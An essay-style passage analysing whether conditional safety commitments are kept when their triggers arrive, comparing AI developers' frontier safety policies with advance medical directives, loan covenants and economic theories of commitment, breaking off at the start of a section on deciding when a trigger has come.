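# Whether conditional safety commitments are followed when their conditions arrive

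## What a conditional safety commitment is and what counts as following it

A conditional safety commitment is a rule, set in advance, that requires a stated protective step if a stated condition arrives. Patients leave such rules for their doctors, banks write them into loans, and pilots and launch crews work under them. Since 2023, AI developers have also published them for dangerous abilities that their models might acquire. In AI policy they are usually called "if-then commitments". People make these rules because it is easier to decide sensibly before an emergency than during one. A rule does good only if somebody applies it when the condition arrives, and by then that person may have strong reasons not to.

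### The parts of the rule

A woman of seventy signs an advance directive, which gives written instructions for her medical care if she can no longer decide for herself. It says that doctors are not to put her on a ventilator if she has advanced dementia and no longer recognises her children. Eight years later an ambulance brings her to hospital with pneumonia. The *trigger*, the condition that should set the promised step in motion, is the dementia together with the loss of recognition. The *reader of the trigger* is whoever decides whether the condition holds, in this case a doctor who has never met her and who hears from a daughter that her mother knows her on some days and not on others. The *response* is to treat her without the ventilator. While her mind was sound, she could have made an *amendment* by changing the text of the directive. It is too late for that now, but the doctor can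 still make a *waiver*, which means leaving the directive in place and not applying it tonight. Breaking the rule may lead to a complaint or a lawsuit, but there may be no penalty if the family wanted the ventilator anyway.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, can be divided into the same parts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, could deploy or store a model only if the model's abilities were far enough below the policy's capability thresholds (levels of AI ability that call for stronger safeguards), or if the model had passed a threshold and the company had put the stronger safeguards in place and assessed the model again. The trigger was passing a threshold, but the company had to show that a model was still well below one, so doubt alone could trigger the response. The response was a package of safeguards called ASL-3, for the third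 "AI Safety Level", against misuse of the model and theft of its weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy. The underlying promise was not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic interprets this trigger itself and can amend the policy. Under the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July 2026, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The same officer makes judgment calls on what the policy means. Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary, and the governance section sets no fixed penalty for a breach. Staff can report suspected breaches, and the company promises to investigate them and tell the board of any serious one. About once a year, an outside party checks whether the company kept to the main procedures.

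The two cases differ mainly in who controls the rule. The patient writes it, but other people interpret it and carry it out, and by the time it applies she can no longer change it. Anthropic writes its own rule, judges whether the trigger has been met, and carries out the response. It may also change the rule shortly before it would apply, provided that the board agrees and the new version is public by the day it takes effect.

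### How the form entered AI policy

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, credits the idea to several sources, including the researcher Paul Christiano, the UK government, Holden Karnofsky and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Karnofsky worked with METR in 2023 to define such policies and argue for them publicly. His 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, set out the standard form. Once a model has capability X, its developer must have mitigations Y in place, and must delay deployment or development if they aren't ready.

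His worked example shows how much detail the short form leaves out. The trigger is a model that could coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He suggested what "novice" might mean (a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, no deep expertise) and what "substantial chance" of success might mean (above 10 per cent, say). Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model meets this description, since it would involve releasing a weapon. Testers instead use laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute or, far more often, question sets that are easier than the real task. A model that fails the easier test is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, so he suggested starting the response early, when tests show that the capability is near. The developer may then deploy the model only where a determined user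 would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can do neither should not deploy or even keep the model.

Karnofsky preferred conditional commitments to restrictions that start immediately, and he gave several reasons in the Carnegie Endowment paper. He believed that the best models of 2024 could not yet do catastrophic harm, while the safeguards were expensive and partly unsolved; users could still talk models out of their refusals. A commitment that takes effect only at a capability threshold does not restrict weaker models. It also lets people who disagree about timing sign the same document, because someone who expects the capability next year expects real safeguards next year, and someone who thinks it is decades away expects to do little beyond testing until then. Evaluators learn what to test for,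 and a company that expects to reach the threshold in a few years can plan for the staff and security it will need. Finally, he hoped that voluntary commitments would serve as prototypes for regulation.

Karnofsky told readers not to expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. He proposed an *escape clause*, written into the rule in advance, that would let a developer stop adhering if a rival outside the scheme came close to building more capable models. Under his plan, audits, formal standards and eventually law would take over from the voluntary stage. In December 2024, his *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) described six capabilities that could serve as triggers.

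These ideas date from 2024, and events have since tested them. In the post announcing version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) noted that California, New York and the European Union had begun to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It also reported that government action on AI safety had moved slowly and that thresholds had created less agreement about risk than it had hoped.

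Most of the AI record comes from three developers' documents. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came first, in September 2023, and the company rewrote it comprehensively in February 2026. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels, High for abilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and Critical for abilities that could open new ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's management decides. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and calls its triggers Critical Capability Levels. An outside assessment, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, finds that the April 2026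 version still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with broadly similar policies.

### Five outcomes

When the condition arrives, or comes close, one of five things happens to the rule.

1. Followed as written: the reader declares the trigger met, and the full response follows on time. The doctor finds the directive, judges that it applies, and treats the woman without a ventilator.
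2. Followed in reduced form: the response comes late, or only part of it comes. Anthropic (2026), on its page of policy updates, reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval its policy then set.
3. Waived for the case: someone accepts that the condition has arrived and sets the rule aside once. A bank overlooks a borrower's breach of a covenant (a loan condition whose breach gives the lender the right to act) for a single quarter, and the covenant stays in the contract.
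4. Amended before or as the condition arrived: the text changes, so the old response never falls due. Anthropic first promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, and it restructured the policy in 2026 before reaching the higher levels.
5. Trigger never acknowledged: the condition arrives and nobody with authority declares it. The directive lies in a drawer at home, and the hospital treats the woman as though she had never written one.

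A case counts as a waiver only if whoever sets the rule aside admits that it applies. If they instead stretch the definition until the condition seems not to hold, the case belongs under the fifth outcome. Using an escape clause in the circumstances it names counts as following the rule, because the clause was part of the promise. Acting early, on a suspicion that the condition holds, also counts as following the rule.

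A single episode can also fall under two headings. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards and, according to its own list of policy versions, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The old text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers that the standard had to stop; the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not depend much on theft by employees, which may well be right. Even so, the company seems to have followed its rule on activating the safeguards but amended the security standard as the condition arrived.

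Amendments can also tighten a rule. In August 2026, when one of its models may have been at the Critical level for cyber-attack, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would extend the Preparedness Framework to cover safeguards during training as well as deployment. The fourth outcome therefore needs a note on whether the amendment tightened or loosened the rule.

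### Two problems of measurement

A rule whose condition never arrived provides no evidence of compliance. Suppose that a hundred organisations each adopt one rule, that everyone agrees the condition has arrived in twenty cases, and that twelve of those twenty organisations do what they promised. The compliance rate is 12 in 20, or 60 per cent. Reporting that 92 of the hundred complied would be wrong, because as far as anyone knows, the condition never arrived for the other eighty. Now suppose that four of the eighty had weakened their rule just before its condition arrived, and that for six more the condition arrived but nobody admitted it. The rate falls to 12 in 30, or 40 per cent, and the ten added cases are the least likely to be documented.

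Counting only triggered rules also creates a bias in the other direction, because it leaves out rules that succeed by preventing their own trigger. For example, a borrower who fears a debt covenant may keep debts low enough never to trigger it. I know of no clean correction for either bias, so the best one can do is state which cases a percentage includes.

The second problem is vagueness, since almost any conduct fits a vague rule. The Carnegie Endowment paper pointed out that Google DeepMind's first framework did not state which safeguards went with which capability level and left the company to choose case by case. Similarly, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside reading of the April 2025 version, observes that the framework does not yet specify the responses to Critical thresholds. When OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*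 (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra, it paused internal work that fell short of stricter security controls. The pause was a real and apparently burdensome step, but it is hard to tell whether it was the full response or a reduced one, because the framework never specified the response.

Triggers can be unclear in the same way. Anthropic found its pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Slower laboratory studies gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. Later the company had to decide what its threshold for automated AI research meant. In its policy's July 2026 changelog, it explained that AI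 tools could speed research up dramatically without crossing the threshold if overall progress stayed level or slowed. Someone who had read only the earlier wording could reasonably have concluded that this would cross the threshold.

A developer that makes a precise commitment is easier to blame for breaking it. Outsiders could tell that Anthropic's evaluations were three days late because its policy specified an interval. The next version lengthened the interval to six months and replaced several other numerical requirements with general ones. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced rushed testing, which is plausible, but the change also left outsiders fewer ways to catch a breach. Counting admitted breaches therefore favors developers with the vaguest commitments. It is fairer to compare a developer's conduct with the text as it stood before the condition seemed likely to be met,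 and to record "cannot tell" where that text supports two readings.

### Following a rule and being right to follow it

Assigning a case to one of the five outcomes does not imply that anyone's judgment was good or bad. Medical researchers measure *concordance*, the agreement between the care a patient asked for in advance and the care the patient received, and high concordance does not show that the care was wise. Karnofsky also separated whether a commitment is followed from whether it is wise. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, he assumed for the sake of the example that the rule's benefits exceeded its drawbacks, and added that whether any real commitment is wise depends on the specific risks.

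The distinction matters most when the maker of a rule has a serious argument for dropping it. A rule may be right to make even though its maker will later have reason to break it, which economists call time inconsistency. Some departures will be excuses, while others will correct a mistake. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. If so, keeping the old promise might have been a mistake, but the record would still read "amended before the condition arrived". Similarly, if a week on the ventilator would have cured the woman's pneumonia and sent her home to a daughter she still knew on good days, using it may have been the kinder choice for the doctor on the night shift to make, but it still counts as a waiver.

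## Why a rule that was right to make can be costly to keep

A plan is time-inconsistent if it stops being the best one for its maker even when everything has turned out as the maker expected. This differs from abandoning a plan because of new information, as when a patient hears of a better treatment or a company finds that its test measured the wrong thing. Careful drafting doesn't prevent time inconsistency, and the pressure to abandon a rule comes when its condition is met.

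### Where the inconsistency comes from

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a person who chooses the best spending plan for the years ahead and is free to reconsider it later. Strotz concluded that the person generally won't follow the plan, even if tastes and income develop just as expected, because of the way people discount the future. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is a birthday, and that reason matters equally however far off the date is. But the person may also value the champagne more as the date gets closer.

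Suppose a man counts everything that happens after today at half its value. A chore will take him 8 units of effort and bring him 10 units of benefit the next day. A week ahead, he counts the effort as 4 and the benefit as 5, so the chore looks worthwhile. On the day itself, he counts the effort as 8 and the benefit still as 5, so he puts it off. Strotz proved that a person avoids such reversals only by discounting at a constant rate, so that an event *t* years away has the weight *k* to the power *t*, with *k* fixed. The relative weight of two future dates then stays the same as they draw closer.

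Strotz described two ways to cope. A person can precommit, either by removing the later choice or by "contriving a penalty for his future self", or he can give up the ideal plan and choose the best one he will actually follow. A developer that doubts it will keep a commitment has much the same options. It can attach a penalty to breaking the commitment, or it can promise less.

The problem can arise without impatience. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) gave the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. Once houses are there, however, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People who foresee this build the houses, and the government then builds the dams. Patents raise the same problem. Once an invention exists, society gains most by letting everyone copy it, but inventors who expect that have less reason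 to invent.

Their central example was inflation. They assumed that unemployment *u* depends on the gap between the inflation people expected, *x*ᵉ, and the inflation they got, *x*:

*u* = λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*) + *u*\*

Here *u*\* is the "natural" rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. If λ is 0.5, *u*\* is 5 per cent and people expect no inflation, the government will be tempted to create 4 per cent inflation to lower unemployment to 3 per cent. But people who understand the temptation will expect that inflation, so unemployment will return to 5 per cent and the inflation will remain. A government that had to keep prices stable would have the same unemployment without the inflation.

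Kydland and Prescott assumed that people forecast inflation correctly on average, and they acknowledged that economists still disputed this. They argued that partly predictable policy was enough for their conclusion. In their account, even a policymaker who weighs the whole future correctly leaves out the benefit of people expecting a policy, because by the time of the decision that benefit has already happened or failed to happen. The Nobel committee singled out this insight when it awarded them the 2004 prize.

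The economist Thomas Schelling, who studied bargaining and nuclear strategy, considered the matter from the point of view of the person who hears the promise. A threat of mutual harm works by being believed, and carrying it out once it has failed only hurts both sides. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, concluded that such a threat fails unless the person making it can show he would have an incentive to carry it out when the time came.

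The same test applies to promises, working backward from the last decision. We first ask what the promiser will prefer at that point, and then what other people will do now if they foresee it. Schelling's example is a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner. The prisoner sincerely offers to keep quiet, but once free he would have every reason to talk, so the kidnapper can't rely on the offer and both are worse off. Schelling also pointed out that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued, which helps them borrow because nobody would lend to a company that couldn't be held to its debts.

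### A worked example

In the book that grew out of this work, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) treated a commitment as a penalty that people attach to their own later conduct. A perfectly firm commitment would carry a penalty so large that nothing could outweigh it. Real penalties are finite, and if the penalty is smaller than the temptation, the person still breaks the promise and suffers the penalty as well.

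Suppose an AI developer promises to pause if a model reaches a dangerous capability. When the developer writes the rule, it values the pause at *h* = 20, in arbitrary units. It would lose *s* = 12 by breaking the promise, through damaged trust, staff resignations and trouble with regulators. It doesn't yet know how much it will lose by pausing. That loss, *c*, may turn out to be 5, 15 or 40. When the trigger arrives, the developer keeps the rule only if *c* is no greater than *s*.

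| Cost of pausing (*c*) | Worth pausing by the first judgement (*h* = 20)? | Kept if *s* = 12? | Kept if *s* = 20? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 40 | No | No | No |

At a cost of 15, the developer breaks a promise that it would have wanted to keep when it wrote the rule. Raising *s* to 20 would make it keep the promise. At a cost of 40, the developer also breaks the promise, but it would have agreed to that when it wrote the rule. An outsider who sees only the two breaches can't easily tell them apart, because the developer knows its costs better than anyone else and has reason to exaggerate them.

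The example makes the strong assumption that *h* no longer counts at all by the time the trigger arrives. This could happen because the benefit of the pause goes mainly to other people, or because the developer has already gained whatever trust the promise was going to bring. If the developer still gave *h* some weight *w*, it would pause whenever *c* was at most *s* + *wh*. A weight of 0.15 would be enough for it to go through with the pause that costs 15. A little lasting concern for the original purpose can therefore have the same effect as a considerably larger penalty.

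Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argued that policymakers hold back from strong commitments, which here would mean a large *s*, largely because a stronger commitment costs more to abandon. Suppose the three costs in the example are equally likely and the penalty is a real loss. With *s* at 12, the developer gains 15 in the lowest-cost case and loses 12 in each of the other two, an average loss of 3, which is worse than having no rule. With *s* at 20, it gains 15 and 5 and loses 20, which averages zero. With *s* at 40 or more, it would pause every time, but the average would still be zero because the pause that costs 40 brings a benefit of only 20.

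The three costs are probably not equally likely. A dangerous capability may well arrive when several developers are close to it and competition is fiercest, so the trigger would tend to come when pausing costs the most. Suppose the probabilities, from the lowest cost to the highest, are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. With *s* at 12, the developer keeps the rule in only one case out of six, compared with one in three if the costs were equally likely. Raising *s* to 20 increases compliance to one half, compared with two thirds under equal odds.

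This correlation also changes how to interpret a breach. With equal odds, the developer would have condemned half of the breaches at *s* = 12 by its first judgement. With the less favourable odds, that share falls to two fifths, so a larger share of breaches is defensible even though compliance has halved. A good record when compliance requires little sacrifice is therefore weak evidence about cases where it requires a lot, even for the same organisation and the same rule.

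*An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Schaumburg and Tambalotti, 2003) models a policymaker who makes the best possible plan, is tempted to renege on it, and gives in with a constant probability. This treats credibility as a matter of degree, which seems right. But a constant probability leaves out the correlation between when a commitment is triggered and how hard it is to keep. For dangerous AI capabilities, that correlation may matter more than the average probability of reneging.

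### Escape clauses

Strotz thought the real puzzle was why people bind themselves so rarely. His explanation was that they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they give something up to keep their options open. An escape clause is meant to keep the valuable options and remove the tempting ones.

In the worked example, suppose the rule has a clause that releases the developer whenever pausing would cost more than 20, and that breaking the rule in any other case carries a penalty of 20. The developer pauses when the cost is 5 or 15, and is released when it is 40. Its average gain is about 6.7, compared with zero with the same penalty but no clause. The clause improves the rule because it removes the penalty for a breach that nobody would have wanted to prevent.

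It is hard to find out what pausing would cost a developer, because one facing a cost of 15 has an incentive to report 40. One remedy is to set a price for release from the commitment. At a price of 20, a developer facing a cost of 15 would rather pause and one facing 40 would rather pay, so nobody has to inspect the accounts. A developer that pays loses as much as it would from a penalty of 20 in lost trust, but the money can go to the people who bear the risk, whereas lost trust benefits nobody.

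Economists have studied a similar device for central banks. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would harm the government. In ordinary times the government may be tempted to allow more inflation, but dismissal isn't worth the harm, so the banker holds inflation down. After an extreme shock dismissal would be worth it, and the banker, knowing this, does what the government wants.

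Flood and Isard (1988), in *Monetary Policy Strategies*, argued for combining a simple rule that outsiders can verify with discretion for rare shocks. They found this attractive where time inconsistency is a serious problem and where waiting to learn the right response to a rare shock would be harmful. Both conditions plausibly hold for dangerous AI capabilities. But nobody has much experience with those capabilities, so a developer could describe almost any trigger as a rare shock and use its discretion to avoid following the rule.

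An escape clause can also bring about its own use. A government that pegs its currency may reserve the right to devalue in an emergency. If investors expect a devaluation, they sell the currency or demand higher interest rates, and defending the peg becomes so expensive that the government devalues. Had investors been calmer, the government might not have used the clause for years. The country can end up worse off than if it had fixed its exchange rate irrevocably.

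In his bargaining essay, Schelling advised leaving as little as possible to judgement. If a threat applies beyond a vague limit, both sides will want to agree, when the moment comes, that nobody has crossed it. He suggested tying threats to visible acts, even somewhat arbitrary ones, such as carrying a weapon rather than intending to use it. He also suggested dividing a large threat into small ones, because a modest response to each step is more believable than a drastic response at the end. Karnofsky's proposed escape clause would need the same care, because the developer could claim too early that it was released from its commitment unless somebody else decides when an outside rival is close enough to a more capable model.

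### Renegotiation

An escape clause fixes the terms of release in advance. The parties can also wait and negotiate a release when the time comes, and Schelling saw that this possibility weakens many commitments that seem binding. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. He shows the seller the bet, and the seller seems to have no choice but to accept $16,000.

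But the seller can approach the third party and offer a small sum to cancel the bet. If the third party refuses, the seller will sell at $16,000, the buyer will have kept his word, and the third party will get nothing. The third party therefore does better to accept, and the bargaining starts again. Schelling explained that a penalty payable to somebody is a transfer, and people can rearrange transfers if they can all be included in the negotiation. The buyer would be safer if he had made the bet with too many people for the seller to approach, or with a firm whose business depended on never renegotiating.

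Renegotiation can also help if the person a promise protects has the right to waive it. In the pause example, suppose that a group of people at risk values the pause at 20 and can enforce the promise with a penalty well above 40. If pausing costs the developer 15, the developer won't offer more than 15 and the group won't accept less than 20, so the developer pauses. If pausing costs 40, the developer can pay the group 30 to waive the promise, which leaves each side 10 better off. The developer therefore pauses only when the pause is worth more to the group than it costs the developer, and nobody has to foresee these cases when writing the rule.

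Schelling suggested defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release. A bank that has lent money under a covenant has roughly this power, but the public doesn't have it over a developer's published safety policy. By that definition, a policy that a company can amend on its own authority is weaker than a promise. When the company changes the text, it releases itself from the commitment, whereas a lender could have refused the release or charged for it.

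Even a lender's power to release a borrower from a covenant has a drawback, because a borrower who expects a release will take less care to comply. Forgiveness may be sensible in every case and still weaken the rule as a whole, as in the flood plain example.

### Promises that depend on a rival

The discussion so far has taken the loss from pausing as given, but it often depends on whether a rival pauses too. The table uses payoffs from one of Schelling's games, relabelled for two AI developers, A and B. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

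| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Without promises, both continue. If B pauses, A gets 2 by continuing and 1 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 0 by continuing and −1 by pausing. B faces the same choice, so each gets 0, although each would have got 1 if both had paused.

An unconditional promise by A alone leaves A worse off, at −1, because B can count on A's pause and continue. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone is about this cell of the table. Schelling found that if both sides choose at the same time, both must promise. If they choose in turn, the one who chooses second must be able to make a conditional promise, in this case that B will pause if A has paused. If B promised to pause whatever happened, A would continue and get 2.

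Each promise still needs a penalty for breaking it. A developer that continues while the other pauses gets 2 instead of 1, so the penalty must be at least 1. Even with a penalty, if each developer promises only to pause if the other does, both can continue forever without breaking their promises. To prevent this, one has to pause first, or both have to agree on a date.

Each must also be able to see what the other is doing. Schelling wrote that enforcement requires an authority able to punish and some way of telling whether punishment is due, and he thought disarmament talks showed how hard it is to supply either. He suggested that two parties without such an authority can sometimes build trust by dividing a large exchange into many small ones. A party that cheats on one instalment then gains little and puts the rest at risk. For developers this might mean a series of short, inspected pauses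 instead of a single long one, provided a short head start isn't decisive.

Unilateral promises can be useful in games with different payoffs. Schelling's example is a witness to a crime whom the criminal would otherwise kill. The witness gains by promising silence, even with nothing promised in return, if he can make the criminal believe him. A country about to acquire an overwhelming surprise weapon may also want to renounce it, so that a frightened enemy doesn't strike first. In both cases the promise removes the other side's reason to do harm. But in the table, a lone pause gives B no reason to stop, because B does better by continuing.

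### Whether a rational agent can keep a promise that no longer pays

All of this assumes that the promiser will break the promise once it is in their interest to do so. Some philosophers deny that a rational person must act this way. The standard test case comes from Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire shows you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to be paid, and whether you are paid will be settled before the afternoon.

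You would gladly be ill for a day to get a million dollars, so you would drink if you had to. But you know that tomorrow afternoon you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to, so it is hard to see how you can intend tonight to do it. You can't plan to form the intention and then change your mind, because someone with that plan doesn't intend to drink. The obvious solution is to bind yourself, for instance by agreeing to give up your fortune if you don't drink, but the billionaire's contract forbids all such arrangements.

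Kavka concluded that people can't form an intention just because having it would be useful. Reasons for acting limit what they can intend, just as evidence limits what they can believe. If he is right, a developer that can see it would abandon a pause costing 15 cannot sincerely intend to carry out that pause when it makes the promise, however much it would gain from having the intention. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, modeled the choice mathematically and judged the action the model recommended to be irrational, which suggests that the difficulty doesn't come from Kavka's informal presentation.

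Edward McClennen and David Gauthier took the other side. McClennen defended what he called resolute choice, in which a person adopts a plan and then acts on it because it was the plan, even when another act would look better considered alone. He argued that resolute people fare better than people who bind themselves in advance, which uses up resources, and people who choose only plans they expect to follow, which means giving up better ones. A resolute person gets the better plan without using resources to bind themselves to it.

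Gauthier proposed a limit on such loyalty. When the time comes, the agent should ask whether carrying out the plan still leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. In Kavka's story it does, since a million dollars and a day of illness are better than neither, so she should drink. In the worked example, suppose the developer has already gained trust worth *h* = 20 by making its promise. If it loses 15 by pausing, it is still 5 ahead of where it would have been without the promise, so it should pause, but if it would lose 40, it would end up 20 behind and may stop. A developer that reasoned like this would act as if *s* were 20 without anyone having to impose a penalty.

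The main objection is that this comparison is the wrong one. By the afternoon the money is already in the bank, drinking the toxin can't affect it, and never having made the plan is no longer an option. Strotz had already taken this view in 1955, when he wrote that it isn't rational to follow an old plan merely because it was once the best if it is not the best now. Defenders of resolute choice reply that people who reason this way never get the million. Their critics can grant that and still say it shows only that it pays to be the sort of person who drinks, which doesn't make the drinking itself rational. Kavka thought that someone who has good reason to intend an act but not to do it can't be rational in every respect, and he allowed that a person who took pride in never breaking a promise to himself might win the money.

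The objection seems stronger the more the plan's benefits lie in the past. It is weaker when keeping one promise makes the next one believable, but then keeping the promise still brings a benefit, and ordinary backward reasoning can explain why someone keeps it.

Organisations face a further obstacle, because the public has no equivalent of the billionaire's brain scanner for reading a company's intentions. A resolute developer and one that will give way at a cost of 15 can publish the same policy word for word. Even if resolute choice is rational, outsiders deciding how far to rely on the policy will need other evidence, such as what the developer would lose by breaching it or how the developer behaved when keeping an earlier promise was against its interests.

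## Whether advance directives are found, read and followed

Advance directives have a mixed record, which suggests that conditional commitments don't fail mainly because their makers are tempted to break them. The patient who wrote the directive can usually no longer change it, and the doctor who has to carry it out rarely gains much by ignoring it. Many of the failures happen before anyone has a chance to disobey.

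Shapiro (2012) distinguishes two types of directive. A proxy directive, usually a durable power of attorney for health care, names somebody to make the patient's medical decisions. An instructional directive, usually a living will, gives guidance on the type and amount of care the patient wants. A living will has both a trigger and a response, while a power of attorney only settles who will decide.

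Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) argued in *Enough* that living wills can work only if five conditions hold. People must have one, know what treatment they would want, and state it clearly. The document must then reach whoever makes the decisions, and that person must understand it and act on it. If each condition held for 80 per cent of people, independently of the others, all five would hold for only about a third.

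### Getting the directive into the record

In the early 2000s about 18 per cent of Americans had a living will, according to Fagerlin and Schneider. In a study of dialysis patients that they cite, all the patients thought living wills were a good idea, but only 35 per cent had one. Some people put off writing one, some doubt that it would change their treatment, and many would rather leave the decision to their families. In Korea, about 3.5 per cent of adults had prepared a directive three years after the country passed a law on life-sustaining treatment, according to *Comparison of the end-of-life decisions of patients with hospital-acquired pneumonia*. In a 36-country study included in the review *Translation of patients’ advance directives in intensive care units*, 9 per cent of the patients who died or had their treatment limited had a written directive.

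A written directive still has to reach the hospital. Lawyers draw up roughly half of American living wills, and 62 per cent of patients don't give theirs to their doctor. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a review of the charts of 182 patients who had completed living wills before they were hospitalized. Only 26 per cent of the charts recorded accurate information about the living will, and 16 per cent contained the form. In another study, 35 per cent of patients who moved from a nursing home to a hospital had their living wills with them.

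SUPPORT, an American study whose main results appeared in 1995, tested whether hospitals could do better, using 9,105 seriously ill patients at five teaching hospitals. Partway through, a federal law, the Patient Self-Determination Act, began to require hospitals to tell patients about directives and to note existing ones in the record. The researchers then added a randomised trial of further help, in which a nurse encouraged patients, relatives and doctors to talk about treatment and to complete and use directives, and doctors received forecasts of their patients' chances.

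*Advance directives for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Teno, Lynn and colleagues, 1997) examined how the law and the nurse affected directives. About 21 per cent of patients had a directive, and neither changed that share much. But hospitals can evidently get more of the existing directives into the medical record. The share mentioned there rose from 6 per cent before the law to 35 per cent after it, and to an average of 78 per cent among patients who also had the nurse's help.

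The repair made no detectable difference to decisions about resuscitation. Among patients treated after the law without the nurse's help, a discussion of resuscitation was recorded for 38 per cent of those with a directive and 33 per cent of those without. Of the patients who wanted to forgo resuscitation, 58 per cent with a directive had a do-not-resuscitate order, compared with 54 per cent without. Staff attempted resuscitation at 9 per cent of deaths among patients with directives and 17 per cent among those without. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the last is large enough that the study may have missed a real effect. Results were similar for patients who had the nurse's help.

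This is partly because doctors may not know about a directive even when it is noted in the chart. By the second week of the study, only one doctor in four was aware of a patient's directive. Only 12 per cent of patients with directives had talked with a doctor when completing them, and 42 per cent said they had ever discussed the document with their own doctor.

### What the documents contained

Even a doctor who read the directive often found little to act on. Teno, Licks and colleagues (1997) examined the records of 4,804 SUPPORT patients from the two years after the law in a companion analysis, *Do advance directives provide instructions that direct care?* They collected 688 directives from 569 patients. Two-thirds were powers of attorney, and most of the rest were standard living wills. Only 90 gave any medical instruction beyond naming a proxy or repeating the standard wording. Of those,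 36 gave specific instructions about life-sustaining treatment, and 22 asked doctors to forgo it in the patient's actual condition.

Nine of those 22 patients (41 per cent) received treatment consistent with the instruction. Two others may have changed their directives after talking with hospital staff. If they did, and their care matched the new wishes, the figure rises to half.

More than nine of the 688 directives may have worked. A power of attorney works when doctors consult the right person, and some of the standard living wills may have applied to patients who were dying. The researchers could compare a specific refusal with the care that followed in only 22 cases, about 3 per cent of the documents. For nearly all the rest, it is hard to say what following the directive would have meant. Powers of attorney can also fail. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study of 39 patients who could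 no longer decide and whose records contained living wills. In 30 of those cases, the person making the decisions wasn't the one the patient had appointed.

Fagerlin and Schneider describe several attempts to remedy this by writing more precise instructions. Early living wills expressed general wishes in general terms, which gave doctors little guidance. Later forms asked detailed questions about particular treatments, and people had to decide more than they could understand. Next came the "values history", a long statement of the patient's beliefs from which somebody else had to infer an answer. When Schneider asked people what their own living wills said, they most often answered, "It says I don't want to be a vegetable."

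Fagerlin and Schneider think property wills work better than living wills because the task is easier. Most people have little property and few plausible heirs. Lawyers write and interpret property wills using formulas refined over centuries, and courts apply default rules when the wording fails. A doctor reading a living will has no such settled meanings to rely on.

Doctors use their own judgement even when a directive is precisely worded. Fagerlin and Schneider report a study of doctors' willingness to follow a directive that named particular therapies, when the patient had also appointed a proxy and discussed the matter beforehand. All the doctors were willing to withhold cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), but 82 per cent would withhold artificial feeding and fluids, 80 per cent antibiotics, 70 per cent simple tests, and only 13 per cent pain medication. The doctors seem to have been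 most willing to follow the directive where it agreed with their own idea of good care.

Relatives often help to interpret the document, and across many studies they predicted the patient's choices correctly about 70 per cent of the time. In a randomised trial that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, relatives who could consult the patient's living will predicted no more accurately than those who couldn't. In a later trial, *Do surrogates predict patient preferences more accurately after a physician-led discussion*, patients and caregivers also agreed poorly at first. After a discussion of the directive, agreement stayed the same or improved on all 12 questions, but the gains weren't statistically significant. Emergency doctors, however, predicted a patient's wishes better when they had the living will, perhaps because they had never met the patient and had no other information.

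A relative who knew nothing about the patient could also get about 70 per cent right by guessing that the patient would refuse every life-sustaining treatment. In *Advance directives for medical care*, a survey of people in Boston, participants who imagined themselves incompetent with a poor prognosis refused such treatment about 70 per cent of the time.

### Deciding that the moment has come

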